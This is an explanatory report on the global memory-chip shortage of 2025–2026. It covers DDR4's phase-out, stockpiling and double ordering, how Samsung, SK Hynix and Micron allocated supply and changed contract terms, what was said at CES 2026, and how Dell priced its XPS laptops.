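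Competition from cheap Chinese chips was one reason manufacturers retreated from DDR4. TrendForce reported that CXMT had raised its capacity from 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 to 160,000 by late 2024 and was using it to make more DDR4 and LPDDR4X. DDR4 brought in about 30% of Samsung's DRAM revenue in 2024, and Samsung planned to cut that to under 10% in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Halts Some DDR4 Production*. A Samsung representative named Chinese competition as a reason for the switch to DDR5. Such competition is an ordinary business reason for the joint retreat that the antitrust plaintiffs found suspicious. CXMT then announced that it too would stop making DDR4, so buyers also lost the supplier that had undercut the others.

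AI was the other reason, because DDR5 and HBM were more profitable uses for the same wafers. Both this shift and stronger demand raised DDR4 prices, although TechSpot attributed the rise only to the shift. Storage servers needed a lot of DDR4 in the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *2Q25 Revenue Ranking among Server DRAM Suppliers* (2025), and some PC makers were stockpiling it.

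The effect on DDR4 was large. For the third quarter of 2025, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 38–43% for PC DDR4 but only 10–15% for conventional DRAM as a whole. A general shortage would have pushed up DDR5 prices too, but on the spot market in August, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip fell 3% to $5.99 while a DDR4 chip of the same capacity rose almost 7% to $9.17, according to figures in Tom's Hardware.

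DDR5 prices rose sharply later. I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* reports that in the autumn TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, because cloud companies were ordering more server memory. By late November 2026, the chip that had cost $5.99 cost $60.33, about ten times as much.

The end of DDR4 cannot explain that increase. Once a maker converts a DDR4 line, the line produces DDR5 instead, so its output is not permanently lost. Some PC makers did switch to DDR5 sooner because DDR4 was so scarce, which shifted part of the shortage to DDR5. Makers of products designed around DDR4, such as routers, TVs and industrial equipment, were hurt most. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $23.75 on December 30, 2025, up 6.8% in a week, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2025). Samsung had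 just made clear that it would not delay retiring DDR4.

### PC sales and the end of Windows 10

Microsoft stopped free security updates for most Windows 10 PCs in October 2025, and many older machines cannot run Windows 11. PC shipments grew 9.6% in the last quarter of the year according to the research firm IDC (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026, *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases*), and 9.3% according to its rival Gartner (2026). Both firms credited Windows upgrades, but they also said that companies had bought early to avoid higher memory prices. The shortage therefore caused part of the growth.

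Makers shipped 21.4 million more PCs in 2025 than in 2024, by IDC's count, but the extra PCs needed little of the world's memory. At 16 gigabytes each, they would need 0.34 exabytes of DRAM, or about 1% of a year's world output if that output is around 40 exabytes. Eight data centers with 40,000 Rubin GPUs each could hold as much DRAM.

That 1% mattered more to PC makers than to anyone else. TrendForce found that PC shipments had beaten expectations and that by early February 2026 even the largest PC makers were running down their DRAM stocks. It forecast that PC DRAM prices would more than double in the first quarter. But it also expected prices to rise by about 90% for server memory and the LPDDR used in phones, neither of which was affected by Windows 10. The upgrade wave can therefore explain at most the difference between the PC increase and the other two.

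By the end of 2026, consumer demand had weakened. 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that DRAM prices were still rising even though phone makers were cutting production and expensive memory was hurting laptop sales. PC makers kept buying because they expected even less DRAM to be available to them in 2027.

### Stockpiling

*Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (Bloomberg, November 2025) reported that Lenovo, the biggest PC maker, was among the companies stockpiling memory. Its finance chief, Winston Cheng, said the company held about 50% more memory than usual.

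Stockpiling could add demand equal to 12% of a quarter's DRAM output. This assumes that PC and phone makers usually keep two months' worth of memory and that they all raised their stocks by 50%, as Lenovo did, so each would buy one extra month's supply. With about 285 million PCs a year at 16 gigabytes each and 1.25 billion phones at 8, that extra month's supply is 1.2 exabytes. If the companies all bought it in the same quarter, prices would jump.

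Stockpiling adds to demand only while buyers' stocks keep growing, and PC makers' stocks were already shrinking by February. It can help explain how fast prices rose around New Year, but it does little to explain why they were still rising in December 2026.

Besides device makers, buyers of enterprise SSDs were also stockpiling in early 2026, according to TrendForce. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentioned reports of hoarding in Shenzhen, Tokyo and California by everyone from street traders to large manufacturers.

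### Why orders overstate demand

Buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need, a practice the trade calls double ordering. They may place the same order with two suppliers and plan to cancel one, or ask a single supplier for extra because they expect to receive only part. Alistair Jones, who runs sales at a small memory company, complained about double ordering in the DDR4 market in *Guys, can we please stop inflating orders?* (Jones, 2025). According to Thairath Online, Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, compared it to airline passengers who find one flight full and book with another carrier, which increases bookings but not the number of travelers.

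Suppose buyers need 100 units of memory and makers can supply 91, roughly the gap that TrendForce's forecasts for 2026 imply. The table shows what happens as buyers expect to receive less.

| Share buyers expect to receive | Units they order | Share of orders filled | Apparent shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 70% | 143 | 64% | 36% |
| 64% | 156 | 58% | 42% |

The real shortage is 9 units in every row. When buyers get less of what they ordered, they order more, which makes the figures look worse again.

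Samsung's statement that it could fill only about 70% of its DRAM orders fits this pattern. If customers were ordering 30% more than they needed, Samsung could cover 91% of their actual needs (0.70 × 1.3 = 0.91). Nobody outside the company can check whether they were, but any estimate of unmet demand based on orders is best read as an upper limit. The chipmakers were also worried about over-ordering. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026) reported that in January they were asking buyers to name their end customers.

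Prices are better evidence of demand than orders, because buyers have to pay them. Micron's DRAM prices rose more than 60% in one quarter of 2026 while the number of bits it shipped barely grew, according to *Micron's memory boom* (Vellante, 2026). Buyers may have stockpiled some of those chips, but they still wanted them enough to pay the higher prices.

Rand Technology, a chip distributor, argued that double ordering was a problem of 2021 and 2022 and that cloud companies in 2026 really needed what they ordered. Rand has an interest in that conclusion, because distributors do well when customers are in a hurry to buy. The argument has some support, since Micron had introduced "take-or-pay" contracts, which make false orders expensive by requiring customers to pay for memory even if they no longer want it. But Chinese cloud companies had such large stocks by autumn 2026 that they cut their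 orders, so data center operators can overbuy too.

### Trade restrictions

American export controls kept CXMT from buying some advanced machines, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly stopped selling their older equipment to Chinese buyers for fear of an American backlash. CXMT still expanded, and in April 2025 the research firm Omdia projected that it would make 2.73 million wafers that year, 68% more than in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily. The market had expected growth of about 20%. The projected increase would be about 93,000 wafers a month, or about 4% of the world's DRAM wafers.

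CXMT might have grown faster without the controls. If it had made 25% more wafers in 2025, the world's wafer output would have risen by about 2.5%. The increase in bits would have been smaller, because CXMT's processes were several years behind. That would have closed at most about a quarter of the gap that TrendForce forecast for 2026.

The controls also reduced demand for memory. DIGITIMES reported that limits on selling Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China helped slow the rise in DDR5 prices in April 2025. In late 2026, Chinese cloud companies ordered less memory partly because they could not get enough GPUs. It is therefore unclear whether the restrictions raised memory prices on balance, but they probably made things harder for American device makers. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) describes how these companies were still weighing their need for conventional DRAM against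 the risks of buying it from China in November 2026.

### Which causes were necessary?

Without the data center boom, there would probably have been no general shortage. TrendForce expected memory supply to grow 23% in 2026, while sales of phones and PCs were flat or falling. If those devices had been the main source of new demand, that much extra memory would have caused a glut.

The shortage also depended on a lack of factories, which the slump had caused. A large fab makes about 4% of the world's DRAM, so two or three more could have closed the gap between supply and demand.

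Memory would still have been short without the Windows upgrades, the stockpiling or the trade restrictions, though prices might have risen more slowly at first. DDR4 is the exception, because it would have been scarce in 2025 and 2026 even if DDR5 had been plentiful. Almost every company that made it was phasing it out.

### An ordinary cycle or a permanent change?

IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (December 2025) called the shortage "a potentially permanent, strategic reallocation of the world's silicon wafer capacity". It argued that chipmakers had for decades planned production mainly around phones and PCs, but that the three big makers were now using their limited cleanroom space and investment to serve the biggest cloud companies first. IDC expected DRAM supply to grow 16% in 2026 and flash supply 17%, which it considered low by historical standards.

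Later estimates support the first part of this argument. Analysts at the bank Jefferies, cited by Fortune (2026), estimated that servers accounted for 60–70% of memory demand by May 2026, up from about 30% before the AI boom. Deloitte added that the shortage may last longer than usual because advanced memory factories now take longer to build and cost more.

IDC's case that the shift to HBM is permanent is weaker. It described the market as a "zero-sum game" in which every wafer used for HBM is one denied to a phone or a laptop SSD. That is roughly true of phone memory until new fabs open, but mostly wrong for SSDs, because makers produce flash and HBM on different lines. Makers could also reverse the move to HBM, and in 2026 some shifted capacity back to DDR5 when it became more profitable. IDC itself said the length of the shortage would depend on how quickly makers could expand.

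Those who expected a bust pointed to that expansion. When profits are high, every maker builds at once, the new fabs open within a year or two of one another, and prices collapse if demand has slowed by then. Bryant (2026), in *Micron’s massive profits are a guarantee of trouble*, based this argument on the makers' profits. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported that investors were already nervous about oversupply, and Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, warned that the danger would come when the new plants started production. The risk is greater because a handful of cloud companies now buy so much of the output. If two or three of them cut their budgets in the same year, phone makers could not absorb the surplus.

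Some analysts held views in between. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* called the memory market "still fundamentally cyclical", but less so than before, because most HBM is not a commodity that buyers can get from any maker. Vellante thought a lasting change and a strong cycle could be happening together, which seems the most likely answer. TechInsights noted that each new source of growth in chips displaces the last one as the industry's priority, so a change of main customer does not by itself end the cycle. Even if data centers permanently buy most of the world's memory, it could become cheap again for phone and PC makers after the next round of overbuilding.

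## Who was supplied first in January 2026, and on what terms?

Memory makers supplied AI chip designers and the largest cloud companies first, followed by the big phone and PC brands. Smaller brands, module makers and home users competed for the rest. Reports from the time are fairly consistent about this order, though no maker published one. Even the companies supplied first were paying much more than before, and most could not get all the memory they wanted.

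### The order of priority

| Buyers | What they could get |
|---|---|
| AI chip designers such as Nvidia | HBM reserved for all of 2026 |
| Largest cloud companies | server DRAM on quarterly contracts, but less than they wanted |
| Most phone and PC brands | 50–70% of the supply they had planned for 2026 |
| Large module makers | 30–50% of the chips they had requested |
| Smaller brands | what distributors had left, at prices that could change within hours |
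| Home users | what shops had in stock, sometimes with a limit per customer |

The percentages come from a Commercial Times report that TrendForce relayed on January 7. Over-ordering probably makes the module makers' position look worse than it was.

In December 2025, Micron expected to meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers, according to Reuters' *Micron forecasts blowout earnings on booming AI market, shares rise 7%* (2025). Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, would not name them, but said he knew of no customer "getting 100% of what they want from us".

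Cloud companies were getting about the same share of the memory they requested as phone and PC brands, but they were requesting far more than a year earlier. If both kinds of buyer receive 60% of what they request, a cloud company that wants twice as much as last year gets 20% more than last year, while a phone maker that wants the same amount as last year gets 40% less.

### The January negotiations

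At the start of January, Samsung and SK Hynix asked Microsoft, Google and other large customers to pay 60–70% more for server DRAM than in the previous quarter, according to a report in the South Korean newspaper Hankyung cited in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK Reportedly Hike Server DRAM Prices 60-70%* (2026). Hankyung also reported that buyers of phone and PC memory faced similar increases. The final server DRAM prices were probably higher, since by early February TrendForce expected them to rise by about 90% that quarter.

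The cloud companies had little bargaining power. Four of them had told Micron in October that they would take as much as it could deliver at any price. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix that autumn to lobby for supplies, and one person involved told Reuters that "everyone is begging for supply". By January, buying teams from Amazon, Google, Apple and Dell were filling business hotels in Pangyo, near Seoul. Google reportedly dismissed some of its buyers (Chen and Wang, *Google reportedly fires procurement execs amid HBM supply crunch*).

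Hankyung blamed the price increases on a surge in HBM orders, partly because the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processor to China. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Making the other 1.3 million, with 141 gigabytes of HBM each, would take about 183,000 terabytes. Even if HBM uses three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as conventional DRAM, that is equivalent to only about 1.4% of a year's world DRAM output, which is too little to explain a price rise of 60% or more.

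Customers wanted two- or three-year agreements. Samsung and SK Hynix refused and kept to quarterly contracts because they expected prices to rise every quarter through 2027. Samsung had already told investors that it "does not want to tie up volumes with a specific customer" while prices were climbing, PC Gamer reported.

A fixed price could have cost memory makers a lot of money. If a module sold for $165 in the first quarter and the price then rose 15% each quarter, to $190, $218 and $251, the average for the year would be $206. A maker that had agreed to $165 for the whole year would receive 20% less per module.

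In other reporting from January, MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, told Mims that makers were already selling capacity for 2027 and 2028. A maker can promise a quantity for 2027 and set the price later, which may explain the apparent contradiction. The makers' policies also differed. In December, Micron said in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that it was making progress on multiyear contracts "with specific commitments".

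### Why the makers put data centers first

Higher profits only partly explain who was supplied first. In September to November 2025, Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 66% in its cloud memory business, 54% in its phone and PC business, and 51% in its other data center business. Phone and PC memory had become so expensive that the margin on it had risen 17 percentage points in one quarter.

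Data center customers also buy in much larger quantities. They accounted for 56% of Micron's revenue that quarter, compared with 31% for phones and PCs. A cloud company that orders 10,000 server modules of 64 gigabytes takes as much memory as 20,000 home users who buy 32 gigabytes each, and the maker has to negotiate, ship and provide support only once.

Many of the biggest technology companies also buy memory far in advance, which secures both the price and the supply, Mims reported. Early commitments help memory makers, which have to start a wafer months before they can sell the chips. Demand from device makers was less certain. In January, Chinese media reported that Xiaomi, Oppo and Transsion were trimming their shipment targets for the year, Oppo by as much as 20%, according to Eastland.

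Losing a major AI customer can hurt a memory maker for years, because the customer designs and tests each processor with particular HBM. Samsung had recently been through this. Its chip division earned only 0.4 trillion won in the second quarter of 2025, when its HBM business was weak, but 16.4 trillion won (about $11 billion) in the fourth, after it began supplying HBM3E to Nvidia. The Nvidia orders account for only part of the recovery, which The Korea Times' *Samsung reports solid recovery in 2025* (2026) also attributes to the rising price of ordinary memory. Cloud companies buy HBM, server DRAM and SSDs from the same few makers, so a cloud company that felt badly treated over server modules could take its other orders elsewhere once supplies improved.

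The makers also had reasons to keep supplying their other customers. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, said in November 2025 that some customers might be unable to do business at all if SK Hynix failed to supply them. A memory maker that drove its phone and PC customers out of business would have fewer buyers in the next slump.

### What "sold out" meant

Of the three DRAM makers, only SK Hynix had said that all its memory for 2026 was sold out, though all three were often described in the news as sold out.

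| Maker | When | What it had sold for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | October 2025 | all DRAM, including HBM, and all flash |
| Samsung | October 2025 | HBM |
| Micron | December 2025 | HBM |

SK Hynix said in an announcement published by StorageNewsletter that it had "secured full customer demand" for its 2026 production. This meant that customers wanted everything it could make. They had not necessarily agreed on a price, since SK Hynix was still negotiating server DRAM prices every quarter. Its customers also included phone and PC makers, so data centers had not taken all of its output.

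Micron said it had agreed on both price and volume for all the HBM it would make in 2026. Samsung had found customers for its HBM and expected to sell three times as much as in 2025. On January 29 it said customers were already trying to reserve supplies for 2027 and beyond. Samsung had said only that it could fill about 70% of orders for DRAM as a whole.

### Low stocks and checks on buyers

Memory makers normally keep enough finished chips to cover an unexpected order, but by January they had few to spare. Samsung's DRAM stock had fallen to about six weeks of supply, roughly half its usual 10 to 12, according to a Hankyung report that TrendForce relayed on January 30. SK Hynix said its DRAM stock had fallen sharply in a year and would shrink further in the second half of 2026. Its flash stock was about as low.

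TrendForce put DRAM suppliers' average stocks at two to four weeks in October 2025, down from 13 to 17 weeks in late 2024, but Micron reported just under 120 days, or about 17 weeks, for the end of November. Micron's figure probably includes unfinished chips, which spend months in the factory and cannot fill an urgent order. The fall in TrendForce's average is therefore more informative than comparisons between companies.

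Stocks were so low that hoarding by one customer left too few chips for others, so Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron began asking buyers to name their end customers and say how much each needed. One buyer said the makers had also asked whether the demand was real, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in EMSNow's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*.

These checks can catch some duplicate orders. If a laptop maker needs 100,000 chips and two distributors each order that many for it, the memory maker can refuse one order. But it cannot see what the laptop maker has ordered from another memory maker. Tom's Hardware reported that the three companies were investigating their customers individually. Sharing customer lists could have broken antitrust law. The similarity of their questions later became evidence in the American lawsuit over DRAM prices.

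The checks probably also favored large customers. A cloud company can point to a data center under construction, while a small electronics firm that buys through a distributor may not know how many devices it will sell. Tom's Hardware suggested that the checks could make device prices rise sooner, because companies could no longer stockpile memory before its price rose again.

### The end of Crucial

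On December 3, 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer brand of memory modules and SSDs. Sadana said the purpose was "to improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments" (Micron, 2025). He attributed the surge in demand to the growth of AI data centers. Eastland named Nvidia as one of the strategic customers.

Micron planned to keep shipping Crucial products to shops and distributors until the end of February 2026 and to honor their warranties after that. It would also continue to sell Micron-branded products to businesses, and it hoped to move Crucial's staff to other jobs in the company.

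Micron kept making memory for consumer devices after it decided to end its Crucial brand, so a new laptop bought in 2026 could still contain Micron memory. CRN Asia's *Crucial's 29-year run ends as Micron pivots entirely to enterprise memory* said the decision left only Samsung and SK Hynix in the consumer DRAM supply chain, but two weeks later Tom's Hardware's *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call* pointed out that Micron was still supplying DRAM to PC and phone makers.

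Micron's closure of Crucial mainly affected people who upgrade or build their own PCs. Micron could sell the same chips to other customers, so the closure did not reduce the world's supply of memory. Micron did not say how many chips Crucial had been using. Other brands could not easily replace Crucial's products, because even large module makers were receiving half or less of what they requested.

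### Apple and the companies that could not finish their products

Apple's contracts secured its memory supply but did not protect it from higher prices. For the first quarter of 2026, Samsung sought to raise iPhone memory prices by over 80% from the previous quarter, and SK Hynix by about 100%, according to a ZDNet report cited in TrendForce's *Samsung May Raise iPhone LPDDR Prices by Over 80% QoQ* (2026). Both companies had reportedly asked Microsoft and Google for smaller increases.

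But Apple had been paying less than other phone makers, and its new prices were still not especially high. For example, if Apple had paid $70 for memory that cost a rival $100, a 90% increase would bring Apple's price to $133, while a 60% increase would bring the rival's to $160.

Apple's agreements were also getting shorter. It usually signed for a full year, but the latest talks had reportedly covered only the first half of 2026. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said Apple was now negotiating prices every quarter instead of every six months, according to AppleInsider's *Ongoing RAM supply and cost crisis isn't an issue for Apple's iPhone*. SamMobile reported that Samsung's memory division had moved the company's own phone division from long-term to quarterly contracts, and that the head of the phone business planned to meet Micron's chief executive to secure memory for the Galaxy S26.

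On January 29, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors that memory had a "minimal impact" on profit margins in the last quarter of 2025 and would have a slightly larger one in the next. Apple could not make enough iPhones, but Cook attributed this to a shortage of advanced processors, according to the transcript in *This is Tim* (Snell, 2026). Apple still expected a gross margin of 48–49%, about the same as before. It later raised the prices of Macs and iPads in June, and in July Cook called the rise in memory prices a "100-year flood", according to *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (Oreskovic, 2026).

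Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said on January 22 that the bigger computer makers and cloud companies had better access to memory, while smaller ones were scrambling for it. Intel was short of processors, so it was trying to send them to customers who could use them rather than to those who were "missing the memory" and "cannot complete the products", according to the transcript published by AlphaStreet. A small PC maker that ran out of memory could therefore lose its supply of processors as well.

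Companies without a contract had to find memory wherever they could. Distributors in Shenzhen were giving quotes that expired within a day, or even an hour, instead of a month. Hwang advised makers of car electronics and telecom equipment to "buy a plane ticket" and ask the memory makers in person. Some companies turned to smaller suppliers such as Taiwan's Winbond, which one customer had asked for a six-year agreement. Some manufacturers bought unsold older devices and reused their memory chips, although this worked only for products whose buyers would accept lower quality.

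### How the terms changed later in 2026

Within a few months, Samsung and SK Hynix were signing even longer agreements than those they had refused in January. Micron announced its first five-year agreement in March. Dataconomy then reported that SK Hynix and Microsoft were finalizing a long-term DDR5 contract, and that Samsung was discussing advance payments of more than $10 billion from Microsoft. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that by the end of July, Samsung had signed five-year agreements with five large data center customers and was close to signing five more.

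The new contracts removed the makers' main reason for refusing, because they usually reset the price every year or half year, so makers could still benefit from rising prices. Many also included a minimum price in case the market collapsed. 박 (2026) reported in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* that customers had also promised Micron $22 billion in advance payments and other financial guarantees, including $18 billion in cash.

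The new agreements were also much more binding. 박 reported that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in August that the company's old "long-term" agreements had lasted only 12 months and were little more than a handshake. The new ones were take-or-pay contracts with no escape clause.

By September, long-term agreements covered about 70% of capacity at Samsung and SK Hynix, 60% at Micron and 50% at Kioxia, according to industry sources cited in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026). Some of that memory was for other industries, including carmakers such as General Motors, which had signed with Micron. Device makers without agreements had to compete for the remaining 30–50%. In October, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly asking Samsung for ten-year contracts, according to *Chinese tech giants seek 10-year memory chip contracts with Samsung* (Shaik, 2026).

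## What was said about the shortage at CES 2026?

Most companies at CES 2026 promoted new products in public and said little about memory. In private meetings and a few interviews, they said they could not get enough memory and expected to raise prices or leave features out. CES is a trade show that the Consumer Technology Association, an American industry group, holds in Las Vegas every January. The 2026 show ran from January 6 to 9, with more than 4,100 exhibitors and 148,392 attendees, according to the association's *Attendance Audit Summary* (2026).

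About 12,000 of those people worked for retailers, distributors and other organizations that buy electronics. Walmart sent 362 people and Best Buy 133. Device makers present the models they will sell in the coming months at the show, and many announce prices there. They have to estimate their costs well in advance. In *"Everybody's Going to Have to Increase Prices", Says ASUS*, Sascha Krohn, a marketing director at the Taiwanese PC maker Asus, told Carcasole that a maker forecasts its monthly sales and agrees with suppliers on the parts. If the product sells better than expected, the maker has to buy more memory later at a new price. In January 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were asking large customers for 60–70% more than in the previous quarter, so a price announced at CES could soon become unprofitable.

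### On the show floor and in the suites

The Consumer Technology Association, which organizes the show, did not mention memory when it announced its forecast for the American market on January 5. Its *U.S. Consumer Tech Revenue to Hit $565 Billion in 2026* (2026) named tariffs and the economy as the industry's main difficulties. It forecast that hardware revenue would grow 3.4% and unit shipments 0.7%, which implies that the average device would sell for only about 2.7% more than in 2025. *PC brands push new launches amid memory crunch* (Lee and Kuo, 2026) reported from the show that PC brands were promoting their new models aggressively.

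Avi Greengart, an analyst at the research firm Techsponential, told the news agency AFP that exhibitors on the show floor were still claiming "our thing is the best and damn the RAM cost". He heard "a very different story" in the hotel suites where device makers, retailers and parts suppliers met, according to The Star's *AI gobbling up memory chips essential to gadget makers*. There, companies were planning to change their products to keep prices acceptable to buyers. The Taipei Times (2026) version of AFP's report said that they would sacrifice features. Greengart thought companies could go wrong by cutting so much memory that a product worked badly, or by paying so much for it that the product became too expensive.

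Sangyeun Cho, who oversees Samsung's US chip business, told AFP that "everybody is screaming for more supply" and that demand from AI was still growing. Samsung sells memory and has an interest in making it sound scarce, but Greengart was hearing much the same from buyers.

Tom's Guide also wrote that memory prices had dominated conversation in the halls, and TweakTown's *Memory crisis expected to last until 2031, supply already allocated for 2026* (2026) said they came up in every private meeting. The 2031 date in the title came from anonymous sources and is little more than a rumor.

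Some claims made during the show were wrong or exaggerated. A representative of Patriot, which makes memory modules, said AI companies had bought "like, 40% of the wafer production", according to PC Gamer's *Trust me, we're not laughing our way to the bank*. This resembles the claim that OpenAI had bought the wafers, when it had only signed letters of intent.

The shortage was also making buyers of other chips nervous. Jochen Hanebeck, chief executive of the German chipmaker Infineon, told AFP that the company's power chips for AI data centers had "nothing to do" with DRAM. But customers had seen what happened to memory and were asking how many Infineon could make. Hanebeck saw "a good chance for a shortage" of power chips too.

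Nvidia and AMD presented AI systems that use huge amounts of memory. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia showed no new graphics cards for consumers, while its Vera Rubin rack could hold as much memory as about 4,670 laptops.

At a press session, a reporter asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether gamers would come to resent AI for raising the price of their hardware, and whether he wished he had bought a DRAM factory. Huang answered only the question about the factory, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hopes AI will help gaming*. He also said Nvidia had long planned its purchases of graphics memory with its suppliers. TrendForce reported that Huang dismissed concerns about Nvidia's own memory supply but called storage "a completely unserved market today".

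### Samsung as seller and buyer

Samsung makes memory and also needs it for its phones, TVs and home appliances, so the shortage helped one part of the company and hurt another. TM Roh, the co-chief executive in charge of those devices, told Reuters that the situation was "unprecedented" and that "no company is immune to its impact". He said some effect from the surge in memory prices was "inevitable" and did not rule out raising Samsung's own prices, according to Dawn's *Samsung to double mobile devices powered by Google's Gemini to 800m units* (2026). Reuters conducted the interview at Samsung's headquarters in South Korea on December 23 and published it on January 5, the day before the show opened.

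Investors were more interested in the memory business. Samsung's shares rose about 7.5% and SK Hynix's nearly 3% on the day the interview appeared, as traders bet that memory prices would keep rising, according to *Unprecedented Memory Shortage Gives Chipmakers Sustained Boost* (Bajwa, 2026).

Wonjin Lee, Samsung's head of global marketing, went further than Roh, saying in an interview at CES that prices were "going up even as we speak" and that Samsung would reach a point where it had to "actually consider repricing our products". *Samsung warns of price hikes as rising memory costs affect all* also reported that Lee was more optimistic about 2026 than about 2025, because he expected people to buy new phones for their AI features.

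In early December, Samsung had told Reuters it would not comment on pricing. *Samsung says RAM costs will likely lead to price hikes soon* (2026) took the change as an attempt to prepare customers for higher prices. That is plausible, since Lee's job is marketing, but he did not name any products, amounts or dates.

On January 8, during the show, Samsung (2026) estimated its operating profit for the last quarter of 2025 at about 20 trillion won ($13.8 billion), up from 6.49 trillion a year earlier. It was the company's highest quarterly profit ever, according to *Samsung smashes profit record on memory boom* (Jo, 2026). The chip division's share turned out to be 16.4 trillion won, or about 82%. Tuoi Tre News reported that when Samsung published its full results on January 29, its phone and display businesses warned of a "challenging year" because of memory costs.

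Making its own memory gave Samsung a more secure supply than other phone makers had, but each chip it put in a Galaxy phone was one it could have sold to another customer at the new, higher price. Its memory division had also stopped giving the phone division long-term contracts, so the phone division probably had to pay much of the increase.

### Why PC makers said so little

Every PC maker that Engadget asked about memory before the show declined to comment, including Dell and Acer. At an Asus preview in Toronto on December 9, Krohn had said that he expected all companies to raise prices but that most were "not talking about it for obvious reasons". He was surprised that some competitors had discussed it. The likely reason for the silence is that a company that announces a price increase early may lose sales to one that doesn't.

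Krohn had not heard of any plans for price increases at Asus itself. Asus announced increases on December 31 and told its sales partners about them again during the week of CES, according to *The PC market braces for an AI-driven storm* (Warren, 2026).

Dell had also been more open in December, when its chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, called this "the worst shortage I've ever seen" in an interview for *The Daring Attempt to End the Memory Shortage Crisis*. He said that spot prices had risen to as much as five times their September level and that Dell's priority was to secure enough parts. At the show, a spokesperson for a small PC maker said, "We're waiting for the AI bubble to pop," but only on condition of anonymity.

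Little of the increase had reached laptop prices yet. Krohn said it took several months to pass from memory makers to device makers and then to shops. According to Tom's Guide, Intel said laptop makers had "about 9 to 12 months" of stock before they might need to set new prices. That looks too optimistic, because HP, which had a stockpile, expected rising memory costs to reduce its PC profit margins by May, and the largest PC makers' DRAM stocks were already shrinking by early February.

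### What happened to the price of Dell's XPS laptops

Dell's new XPS 14 and XPS 16 became the best-known example of the shortage at CES. Dell first told journalists that the laptops would start at $1,650 and $1,850, slightly less than the previous year's models. Warren reported that Dell changed the prices hours before the announcement, and the laptops went on sale for $2,050 and $2,200.

| | XPS 14 | XPS 16 |
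|---|---|---|
| Previous year's models | $1,699 | $1,899 |
| Prices Dell first gave journalists | $1,650 | $1,850 |
| Launch versions, January 6 | $2,050 | $2,200 |
| Base versions, February 12 | $1,600 | $1,750 |
| Base versions on sale, February 26 | $1,350 | $1,500 |

The launch prices were 24% and 19% higher than the ones Dell had first given, but they were not for the cheapest versions. Dell's announcement, *This is XPS Now* (2026), said that only a few configurations were available at first and promised others "well under $2000" in February. Engadget initially presented the laptops as among the first products hurt by the shortage, then on January 12 added Dell's explanation that the cheaper versions would cost about as much as Dell had first said.

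Dell kept that promise. *Dell XPS 14 and XPS 16 with Core Ultra 7 355* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the base versions arrived on February 12, a week early, at $1,600 and $1,750. These prices were lower than Dell had first told journalists. Notebookcheck's *Latest Dell XPS 14 and 16 series is already on sale* reported that Dell took another $250 off two weeks later, but the discount was temporary and excluded versions with more memory.

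By late April the XPS 14 was back at $1,600 in Dell's online store, with 16 gigabytes of memory and a 512-gigabyte SSD. Dell's *New XPS 14 Laptop (2026)* (2026) listed 32 gigabytes of memory, a faster processor and better graphics at an extra $450 each. The three upgrades were probably a single $450 package, because Dell sold the larger memory only with the faster processor. Adding $450 to the base price gives the launch price of $2,050, so most of the apparent price increase in January came from Dell selling a more powerful version first.

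The shortage may still have influenced which version Dell sold first. A company with limited memory has reason to put it into laptops that bring in more money, though Dell did not give this explanation. Memory was also one of the most expensive options. Going from 32 to 64 gigabytes cost $400 more, or $12.50 per added gigabyte, while doubling the base model's SSD to 1 terabyte cost $50.

Dell had also promised at CES that a smaller laptop, the XPS 13, would be the cheapest XPS yet. Dell's *The New XPS 13* put the laptop's starting price at $699, or $599 for students, from June 16. Despite high memory prices, Dell still sold a cheaper laptop, but buyers had to accept a smaller one.

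### How companies planned to use less memory

Michal Siwinski of Arteris, which makes technology for connecting the parts of a chip, said device makers had to pay more for memory, redesign their products or drop some features. Siwinski gave the example of a robot dog that could sniff and roll over but lacked the memory to "bark a serenade".

Better software could make up for some of the missing memory. Larry O'Connor, founder of the storage company Other World Computing, told AFP that engineers were already writing more efficient code and should have done so sooner. He said the industry had been built around cheap software that had become "very bloated over the last 20 years". But rewriting large programs takes time, and a laptop maker has little control over the browser and other programs its customers use.

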